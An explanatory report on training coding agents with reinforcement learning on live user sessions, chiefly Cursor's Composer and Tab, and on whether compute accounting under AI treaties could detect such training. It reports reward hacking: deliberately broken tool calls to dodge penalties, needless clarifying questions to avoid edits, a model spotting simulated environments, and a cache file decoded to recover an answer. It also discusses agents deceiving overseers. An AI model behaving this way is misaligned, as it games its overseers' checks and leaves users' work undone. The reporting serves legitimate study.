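# Training AI agents on live user sessions, and whether compute accounting can detect it

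## Reinforcement learning, serving and the rules that separate them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model on its own attempts at tasks. A program or a person scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies use it to turn language models into agents, which work through a task over many steps by reading files, running commands and checking the results. Much of this training happens in simulated environments that the company builds. But an agent with customers attempts real tasks all day, and the developer can train on those attempts too.

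Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a payment form. The agent edits two files, runs the tests, finds one failing, edits again and reports that it has finished. The programmer reads the change and accepts it. That evening, the agent's developer counts the acceptance as a good score and uses the session, along with many thousands of others, to adjust the model's weights. The next morning, the programmer is working with a slightly different model. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a loop of this kind, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

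Suppose a regulator or treaty partner, the verifier, has to check how much training the developer did, or whether it did any. The verifier may be able to learn how many chips the developer has and how heavily it used them. But during the session, the developer was using those chips to fix a bug for a paying customer. Could the verifier tell that the session was also part of a training run?

### Four stages, one of them already paid for

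Reinforcement learning for a language-model agent is a loop with four stages: generate rollouts, score them, update the weights, and load the new checkpoint.

A rollout, or episode, is a record of one attempt at a task, including the text the model wrote, the tools it called and the results they returned. Scoring turns that record into a number, the reward. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a study of how reinforcement learning runs use their hardware, describes a coding environment that runs the model's program in an isolated container and bases the reward on the share of tests it passes. Tasks without a clean test, such as writing, may need a second model as judge.

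The update starts with a forward pass, in which the training software runs the rollout through the model again. A backward pass then calculates the small change to each weight that would make the rewarded actions more likely, and an optimiser step applies those changes. The developer saves the updated weights as a new checkpoint and loads it onto the machines that generate rollouts, and the loop starts over.

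Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define the goal of this loop as maximising a sum of rewards, which in simplified notation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\right]$$

Here θ is the weights, π_θ is the model with those weights, and E is the average over the rollouts that this model produces, each T steps long. The reward for the first step is r_1, for the second r_2 and so on, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. In older reinforcement learning for chatbots, T equals one because the model gives a single answer and gets a single score. Agentic reinforcement learning has many steps, and the situation changes between them in ways the model can only partly observe, for example when a test fails or the programmer adds a request.

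A raw reward is of little use until the developer has something to compare it with. Group-Relative Policy Optimization, the most common method among open models, has the system attempt each problem several times, usually 8 or 16, and compares every rollout with the group average. The update reinforces the rollouts above the average and suppresses those below it. If all of them score the same, the model learns nothing from the group. A customer's bug normally gets one attempt, so a live session provides no group for comparison. Developers can work around this with the older method REINFORCE, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, because it accepts other baselines, such as an estimate of how well the model usually does from that starting point.

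Generating a rollout is the same computation as serving a customer. In both cases the machines read a prompt, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, pass tool calls to other software and read the results. Engineers call both inference, and Chen and colleagues describe the rollout generator in a training system as a component that performs inference. The generator can take up a large part of the hardware. In one of their runs, 192 chips generated rollouts while 64 did the training. Another run used 128 for each, and a third used more chips for training than for generation. When the rollouts are live sessions, the company generates them by running its ordinary product. The differences are that a customer chose the task and paid for it, and that the developer kept the record.

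The formula above averages over rollouts drawn from π_θ, the model with its current weights. Training is on-policy when it meets this condition, so that the rollouts come from the same version of the model that the developer is updating. Every update changes the weights, so earlier rollouts become out of date. Developers tolerate some of this because making the trainer wait for the slowest rollout leaves expensive chips idle. Two of the runs by Chen and colleagues accepted rollouts up to 16 updates old. But the model learns worse from rollouts that are too old, so a developer who trains on customers' sessions has a reason to release new checkpoints to them often. Jackson and colleagues give this explanation for Cursor's fast release cycle.

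### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. As a rule of thumb, reading or generating a token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N active parameters, and training on a token takes about 6N.

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token, which in many current models are only a fraction of the total. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model that Chen and colleagues trained, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, so its N is 22 billion. The forward pass takes 2N operations per token because each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training runs the same forward pass, then a backward pass that needs two calculations of about the same size, one to find how the result depends on each weight and one to carry the error back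 to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, for a total of 6N. The optimiser step updates each weight only once per batch, however many tokens the batch contains, so its compute is usually negligible.

If the bug fix used 50,000 tokens on a model of that size, serving it took about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP and training on it would take about 6.6 × 10^15. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, which real workloads do not reach, one chip would need about 2.2 seconds for the serving and 6.7 seconds for the training.

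The estimate is reasonably accurate for whole models. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in its main training phase, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists 3 × 10^24 for the model. Both rules leave out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so they underestimate the compute used in very long agent sessions.

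### Tools, agents and the method that connects them

A verifier might care about this kind of training in particular because some proposals for governing AI would allow powerful tools but forbid a certain kind of agent. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and extreme capability, because people might be unable to control them. A system that lacks one of these properties is easier to manage. AlphaGo was superhuman but could only play Go, and a smart, general question-answering system that takes no actions leaves the decisions to people. Aguirre expects such "Tool AI" to deliver most of what people want from the technology and would let companies keep building it, but would put the heaviest liability and licensing requirements on systems with all three properties.

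Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They argue that an agent that plans far ahead has an incentive to deceive its overseers and resist their control whenever doing so helps it reach its goal, and that tests are unlikely to expose this in a sufficiently capable agent. They conclude that governments should bar developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

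A verifier cannot measure "autonomy" directly, but it can at least ask how a developer trained a model. Zhang and colleagues, who survey more than five hundred works, hold that reinforcement learning is the critical mechanism for turning planning, tool use and memory from fixed add-ons into adaptive behaviour. If they are right, a developer who wants a strong autonomous agent will probably run a lot of agentic reinforcement learning, and a verifier who finds none has some evidence that the developer is building only tools, not autonomous agents.

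The inference can fail in both directions. A developer can also make a model more agentic without any reward, by training it to imitate recordings of other agents at work, and a coding assistant that went through heavy agentic reinforcement learning may still be too narrow or too weak to worry anyone. Aguirre concedes that the three properties are hard to separate, since raising one tends to raise the others, and the provisions in *Keep the Future Human* rely on liability, licensing and limits on computation without singling out a training method. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) instead proposes regulating behaviour directly, by the chains of actions an agent carries out on its own. Training is still an attractive place to look because it happens before deployment and uses hardware that inspectors can find.

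### What a rule might forbid

Training on live sessions complicates three kinds of rule, and the verifier would look for something different in the bug-fix example under each.

The bluntest rule would let a developer serve its existing models but not train. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes a halt close to this, in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop research on frontier capabilities but could keep serving the models they have. The agreement behind that halt allows smaller training runs, so a total ban would be stricter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, study the corresponding detection problem, in which an operator declares that a site serves models and the verifier has to find out whether it is secretly training one. Under such a rule, the programmer's session and every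 other session that day are legal, and the developer breaks the rule once it updates the weights.

A second approach allows training up to a cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the most detailed text of this sort used here, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to reach the lower threshold. The draft sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, meaning training that comes after a model's initial training on large datasets. It treats all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training, so this cap would apply to a coding agent already on the market. The draft's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so the update after the bug fix counts. It is less clear whether the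 session itself counts, and at 2N FLOP per token over millions of sessions, that could determine whether a developer is under the cap.

The remaining kind of rule permits training in general but prohibits agentic reinforcement learning. The argument about tools and agents points towards this rule. The draft treaty provides for an "AI Technique Whitelist", a list of approved methods, and the body that maintains it could leave agentic reinforcement learning off. Inspectors would have to confirm that any run above 10^22 FLOP uses only approved methods. They could not do this by counting FLOP, because the same amount of compute could have gone into teaching the model a new programming language from textbooks or into rewarding it for finishing customers' tasks. The draft requires no oversight below 10^22 FLOP, so small updates would escape the whitelist unless the rule added them together.

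### Compute accounting

The usual proposal for checking rules like these is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the basic procedure. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the register is correct, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. To confirm an entry, the verifier might re-run part of the declared work in a computing facility that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds an independent estimate of how much the chips did in total, taken from sensors such as power meters, which the declared work has to add up to. It also explains why one would account for chips rather than other inputs to AI. AI chips are specialised and sit in large buildings, whereas data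 and algorithms take up almost no physical space and electricity has countless other uses.

Compute accounting works best against a developer who trains a large model in secret, because thousands of chips running for months leave a large gap in the records. Even then, the verifier has to rule out hidden data centres, and Baker and colleagues warn that small uses of computing power can fall within the margin of error. Training on live sessions poses a further problem because the register correctly records the chips as serving customers. An auditor who re-ran the programmer's session would get the same bug fix and confirm the entry. Baker and colleagues already consider a simple division into training and inference too coarse for most rules, since companies increasingly use inference to produce training data. With live sessions, the same computation serves a customer and produces training data,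 so only the scoring and the updates are left to account for.

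## How Cursor trains a coding agent on its users' sessions

Cursor has the best-documented production system that trains on live sessions. The company first tried the method on a small model that completes code as a programmer types, then on its agent, Composer. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The published accounts of the training predate the new name and use "Cursor".

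### The Tab model, one step at a time

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next. Each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model either shows a suggestion or nothing, and the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Cursor therefore had a very large record of which suggestions people wanted, without paying anyone to label them.

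Tab's weakness was that it showed too many bad suggestions, which distract people. One remedy is a separate filter. GitHub's Copilot had one in 2022, a small statistical model with 11 inputs that suppressed any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor changed the Tab model itself instead, with a reward that makes a bad suggestion worse than none. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

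$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward shows the suggestions above the threshold and holds back the rest, even though no part of the training asks for an estimate of p. The reward Cursor really uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, the family to which REINFORCE and Group-Relative Policy Optimization belong. These methods rest on an identity:

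$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\, R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action in that state, and R(s,a) is the reward for that action. The term with the logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction, and a rejected one moves them in the opposite direction. Cursor can get everything on the right-hand side from ordinary use of the product. The states and actions come from users' requests, standard training software computes the gradient, and the reward depends on whether the user presses Tab to accept the suggestion.

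The average is over actions from π_θ, so the identity holds only for on-policy data, and Cursor has to deploy each updated model to users to collect more of it. One round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrived at an even rate, Cursor would receive 25 to 33 million in that time. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other developers at the time trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model only every few months.

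The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from showing fewer bad ones. This is a real improvement in a typing aid, but users judge each single-step prediction separately, and the model never has to carry out a plan.

### Why train an agent on real users

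Composer has to carry out plans, searching a codebase, editing files and running commands until it has finished a task or needs the user. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended Tab's method to Composer under the name "real-time RL".

Cursor's argument for training on real users is that people are much harder to simulate than computers. Coding suits reinforcement learning because a developer can closely copy the computer on which the agent will work, which is much harder to do for a robot's surroundings. But Composer also works with a person, who gives vague instructions, changes their mind and decides whether the work is any good. A developer can have another model play the user, but then the agent also learns from that model's mistakes about people. Training on live sessions avoids this problem.

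Live sessions remove another mismatch. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a higher reward. This is one reason Cursor works so hard to make its simulations realistic.

### From session to checkpoint in five hours

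The cycle begins in the user's editor, where code called instrumentation records what the user does and reports it as a signal. Cursor has not published this code, but it need not be complicated. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of the Tab loop, in which the editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection if ten seconds pass or the user edits something else. An agent's work is harder to score this way because the user can keep only part of it, or rewrite it the next day. Cassano says only that Cursor looks for signs that the user was happy or sad about what the model produced.

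Cursor's data pipeline then collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and calculates rewards from them. If each session is 50,000 tokens long, like the bug fix in the payment form, a billion tokens comes from 20,000 sessions. The training system uses the rewards to calculate a change to all of the model's weights, then applies it.

The new checkpoint may still be worse than the old one, so Cursor tests it before releasing it. The tests include CursorBench, which is built from real coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers and described in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. The median task description is only 390 characters, because engineers at work don't write careful specifications. Cursor also tests behaviour, such as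 whether the model leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question.

If the results show no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sends just the differences, which compress to a handful of gigabytes. A full copy of Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters, takes up around a terabyte, and moving it could easily have been a bottleneck. Swapping in the update stops a server for perhaps 30 seconds. Cursor used this system for its simulated training, and Cassano says the live loop relies on the same technology.

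The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can complete four or five in a day. As with Tab, Cursor keeps the cycle short to stay on-policy. Users' reactions are a noisy measure of quality, and Jackson and colleagues say the method needs large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Stale data would also raise the risk of over-optimisation, where training keeps reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

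In simulated training, Cursor accepts slightly old rollouts to keep its chips busy. To stay on-policy, the live loop instead waits for sessions with the latest checkpoint. Cassano calls this "pretty inefficient" because chips sit idle for long periods.

The five-hour figure will probably not last. In March 2026 most interactions were short, and Composer got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback less often, although the feedback is clearer because the user is judging finished work. Cassano says that Cursor is shortening the cycle while it finds stable settings, and will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on how their own programmers work.

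### What the A/B test measured

Cursor's published results for the live loop on Composer come from A/B testing of Composer 1.5. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares the outcomes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

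Jackson and colleagues do not give the underlying rates. If the percentages are relative, and users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82. If 10 of every 100 responses had drawn a complaint, the number would fall to about 9.7. These effects are small, but a company with Cursor's traffic can measure small effects, and they are worth having in a product that people use all day. But the post does not give sample sizes, margins of error, or the number of training cycles that produced the figures.

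The first two measures are very close to what a reward built from user reactions is meant to capture, so their improvement is decent evidence that training on people's reactions led to better reactions. It is much weaker evidence of better general agentic ability, meaning success at long and unfamiliar tasks. An edit might survive more often because the agent solved a harder problem, but also because it matched the programmer's style or attempted less. Latency fell by more than the other measures changed, but the agent could have become faster by planning better or by doing less.

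Benchmark scores from before and after the live training would be a more direct test. Cursor presumably has these scores, since it runs CursorBench on every new checkpoint, but it mentions the benchmark in the post only as a safeguard against regressions. It remains possible that live training improves general ability and Cursor has not published the evidence.

Cursor also withholds most of what an outsider would need to judge the scale of the training. Cassano declined to answer when Sequoia's interviewer asked about the reward signal. The company has not published what share of sessions it trains on or how much compute an update takes, so any estimate of that compute has to start from "billions of tokens". Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company will not train on a user's data if Privacy Mode is on, but may train on their prompts, code and editor actions if it is off.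 Without knowing how many people use Privacy Mode, an outsider cannot work out how many sessions are available for training.

### Two faults in the reward

A model in training will exploit gaps between the reward and what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues think the risk is greater in live training because the reward depends on the whole production system, from data collection to scoring rules, and the model can exploit a flaw in any part of it to score well. They report two cases of reward hacking.

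In one, Composer learned to make broken tool calls on purpose. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly. When the agent tried a hard task and failed, it received a negative reward, which made such attempts less likely. A broken call avoided this penalty because the example was discarded, so training favored broken calls on tasks the agent would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

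In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. The fault was harder to see because a good agent does ask when a request is ambiguous. The reward never made asking another question worse than getting on with the work, and without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it has not published the new formula.

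The Tab reward works on the same principle, since showing no suggestion scores zero and a bad suggestion scores below zero. Cursor intended Tab to hold back in this way, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas an agent that does nothing when asked to fix a bug leaves the programmer with the bug.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives this argument some support. It reports that the model's successor found some elaborate cheats in simulation. When asked to rewrite a deleted function, for example, it found a leftover cache file and decoded its format to recover part of the answer. That cheat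 wouldn't work when a customer asks for a new feature, because there is no deleted answer to recover.

But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both reported cases it didn't. Cursor says it found the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring, not through users' reactions. The faults also reached customers, who for a time used an agent that had learned to avoid work.

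### What simulation did and what users added

Composer 2, released in March 2026, is a much stronger agent than Composer 1.5, but the published evidence suggests that the improvement came from methods other than training on user sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes two phases of training. Cursor first continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated environments.

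Each simulated attempt runs in its own virtual machine, with a full development environment and a copy of the backend that serves Cursor's real users. The system compares groups of rollouts and never trains on the same problem twice. The reward covers correct code, style and communication, with a penalty for length that rises quickly on easy tasks and more slowly on hard ones. Cassano says that when few customers were using Composer 1.5, Cursor borrowed some of the chips that served it to speed up the training of Composer 2.

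On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3. The report attributes the gains over Kimi K2.5 to continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, but gives no result for live sessions. Cursor likewise attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5, from May 2026, to larger-scale training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Because a single mistake in a long rollout may barely affect the final reward, Cursor also used short written hints to correct the model at the point of the mistake.

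Cassano explains that simulation teaches the model to reason and use its tools, and the live loop then refines a model that is already good. The live loop could not produce a good model from scratch, because people do not use a bad agent and so give it no feedback. Cursor had seen something like this with an early prototype of Composer, released as Cheetah. Users liked its speed but, according to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference talk, did not find it capable enough for their daily work. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied much of the infrastructure for Composer 2, calls live training "the cherry on top" and adds that a bad rollout wastes only some computing time in simulation but spoils somebody's work in a live session.

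This is only partly reassuring for a verifier. The published record suggests that a developer could not turn a weak model into a strong agent through live sessions alone. But if a rule allowed companies to serve their existing models and forbade further training, the leading developers would start with agents that millions of people already use, and would no longer depend on simulation to improve them.

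A model can also learn from users' data without reinforcement learning. Sequoia's interviewer suggested that Cursor could continue pretraining on such a scale because so much code passes through its product, and Cassano agreed. The technical report does not say how much of the data came from users. If some of it did, the model learned from their code by predicting the next token.

### What other developers say they do

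Cursor's data policy allows it to use customers' data to "train our models" and does not mention reinforcement learning. The five-hour loop is public only because the company's researchers wrote about it. So a policy that allows another developer to train on user sessions doesn't show whether that developer runs a loop like Cursor's, trains the model to imitate good sessions, turns sessions into simulated tasks, or never uses them.

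OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on content from individuals who use ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. It says that ChatGPT does improve through further training on people's conversations, but doesn't name the method. If someone who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. A separate Codex setting allows training on "full environments". OpenAI doesn't explain what it does with these, but a developer with the complete environment could rerun a customer's task as many times as it liked, and so get the group of attempts that a live session lacks.

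In 2025, Anthropic let its consumer customers choose whether it trains on their data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* applies this choice to chats and to sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and extends storage from 30 days to five years for people who agree. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that, if the user allows it, it will use these sessions and data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. It excludes the raw content that Claude retrieves through connectors to other services, such as Google Drive. A session that relied on a connector would therefore be awkward to train on, because the update has to run the rollout through the model again and some of the tool results would be missing.

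GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) is firmer than either, stating that GitHub "will" train on interactions with the individual versions of Copilot from 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out. The data listed includes outputs that users accepted or modified, which is the kind of signal that Tab learns from. GitHub had already trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees and reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages. This does not establish that GitHub uses reinforcement learning, because a company can also train a model to imitate the accepted outputs.

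All three companies exclude their main business products by default, so possible episodes come only from the sessions of individuals and of organisations that have opted in. Cursor instead excludes sessions in Privacy Mode.

Google has moved individual users of its older coding tools to a newer product, Antigravity. In *Antigravity data training opt out*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user quotes Antigravity's settings page, which says that the product collects interactions for "evaluating, developing, and improving" itself and the models behind it. The user wanted to know whether Google trains its models on prompts and code, and complained that the wording did not make this clear. Google does not collect prompts or responses from people who use Antigravity through Workspace or Google Cloud.

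## Getting a usable training signal from users

Most live sessions end without a grade. The programmer with the broken payment form might accept the fix, ask for a change or simply close the editor, and the developer has to turn that response into a reward. Rating buttons are of limited help because few people use them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. Cursor keeps its scoring rules secret, but several research groups have published theirs, and most of them base the reward on what the user or the computer does next.

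### Scoring an action by what follows it

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw-RL, an independent project from Princeton University, trains the model behind such an assistant while people use it. The method in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that almost every action by an agent has a visible consequence, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a test result. A second model, the judge, reads the action together with its consequence and gives a score of +1, −1 or 0.

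The judge follows written instructions. It scores an action +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It scores an action −1 if the action causes an error, or if the user asks for a correction or rephrases the request. Ambiguous cases get 0. The system can also run the judge several times and take the majority score. In the bug-fix session, the first edit would probably score −1, because a test failed straight after it, and the final report would score +1 once the programmer was happy with the change.

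These instructions are crude in places. They treat every request for a change as negative feedback, so an agent that did exactly as asked can be penalised because the programmer changed their mind about the wording of a button. A command that runs without an error can also score +1 even if it contributed nothing to the task.

A single number also throws away most of what a user writes. If the user complains that the agent should have checked a certain file first, the score records only that something went wrong. OpenClaw-RL therefore has the judge look for a usable correction in each reply or tool result. When there is one, the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and runs the agent's old response through the model again, without generating anything new. In its simplest form, the method then gives each token y_i in the response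 its own score:

$$A_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, h, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, y_{<i})$$

Here, s is what the agent had seen when it responded, h is the hint, and y_{<i} is the part of the response before the token. If the hint raises a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the score is +0.69, and training makes that token more likely. If the hint cuts the probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the score is −1.79. The model acts as its own teacher because it usually does better once it has been told what went wrong. Training moves that improvement into the weights.

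*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the same idea without a judge, by putting the user's whole follow-up message into the prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds an explanation, and the user complains. When the model rescores its response with the complaint in the prompt, the probability of the explanation drops, so training suppresses it and keeps the "yes".

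A vague or mistaken hint can make the probabilities change by large amounts. Wang and colleagues limit this by generating three hints for each response and keeping the one that changes the model's list of likely next tokens the least. They also cap the difference in log probability at 1 in either direction, so −1.79 would become −1. The update then adds the hint-based and score-based terms with equal weight.

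All of this happens while the assistant is in use. The user's software needs no modification, because it sends requests to the server as it would to any other provider of AI models. The model answers the next request while the judge scores the previous action and the trainer works on an update. The system starts a new training step after every 16 usable samples and loads the new weights at fixed points so that nobody has to wait. In the experiments with personal assistants, Wang and colleagues used eight chips: four for training, two for serving users and two for judging.

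### Simulated students, real conversations

Qwen3-32B, an open language model, simulated the users in those experiments. It played a student doing maths homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher commenting on the result. Each had a preference that they left out of their opening message. The student wanted to avoid bold type and numbered lists, which make text look AI-written. The teaching assistant wanted gradings of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". When a response fell short, the simulated user asked for a revision, and the system learned from the request. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first response met the preference in three consecutive sessions. The agent ran on a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters.

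| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory tool) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory tool) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The figures are averages over the three users and five trials. Combining scores and hints was clearly fastest when the users shared a model. With separate models, it was no faster than the memory tools, which store notes about the user without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing a model helped because the three preferences are related. The choice of hint also mattered. In a test with a larger agent, picking hints at random took 16.1 sessions, slightly more than scores alone, while using the selection rule took about 12.5.

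The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used a different measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, the combined method raised a personalisation score from 0.17 to 0.76 for the student and from 0.22 to 0.90 for the teacher after eight training steps. For the student, scores alone reached 0.25, and hints alone reached 0.72 after 16 steps. In the revised experiments, hints alone were by far the slowest method. The combined method did best in both versions, but the results differ on which half of it contributes more.

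Wang and colleagues also trained agents to carry out longer tasks, which is very different from teaching them to leave out bold type. They compared a reward for the final outcome with one that added the judge's scores for each step. Adding the step scores raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that calls tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operates a graphical interface. These runs used prepared tasks with eight attempts at each, and the graphical-interface agent was tested on tasks from its training set. The results are some evidence for step-by-step scoring, but little evidence of how well it would work with live users.

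Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 20,000 conversations with real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot sessions. Some 6,000 of these ended after a single response, so they had no follow-up to learn from. The other 14,000 supplied about 50,000 exchanges. Training on them raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts. So a developer can get a training signal from ordinary follow-up messages without anyone labelling them, but the gains are mostly modest, and none of the tests involved long tasks with tools.

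### Lessons and finished work in place of rewards

A developer can also train on live sessions without calculating a reward. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Microsoft Research in which the model reads records of its past sessions and writes down general lessons, such as a rule it has worked out or a strategy that succeeded. To train these lessons into the weights, the system gives the model a recorded session up to some point and has it write the next response without seeing the lessons. A frozen copy of the model, with the lessons in its prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response, and the update moves the model towards the copy. The developer needs no access to the user's computer, because the model writes only one response at a time, continuing from recorded text.

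Dong, Ye and colleagues tested this on two small text games and withheld the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3×3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target on a 6×6 grid. After each move, the game describes what happened. A 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 7.5% of the Sokoban maps. One round of training on lessons raised this to 21.4%, but training on the raw session records instead raised it only to 7.8%. Further rounds brought further gains, since a better player produces more informative games. In Frozen Lake, a smaller model's responses also shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round.

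Both games are tiny and give clear feedback when a move fails. A customer's codebase often doesn't, so a model could learn the wrong lessons from an ambiguous session.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that Tencent uses in production. It trains a code-completion model purely by imitation, using the code the programmer ended up with. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it takes whatever code is now between them as the correct answer. A second model trims this code to the length of a sensible suggestion and filters out faulty code.

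Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside customers, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not just picked up the habits of one company. The main training set had only 50,000 examples. The product had more than 10,000 daily users who made an average of 273 requests each, so one day's requests outnumbered the training examples by more than fifty to one.

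Neither Echo's completion model nor Online Experiential Learning uses a reward, so a ban on reinforcement learning might not cover them. Both still update the weights, so a ban on all training would cover them.

### One attempt per request

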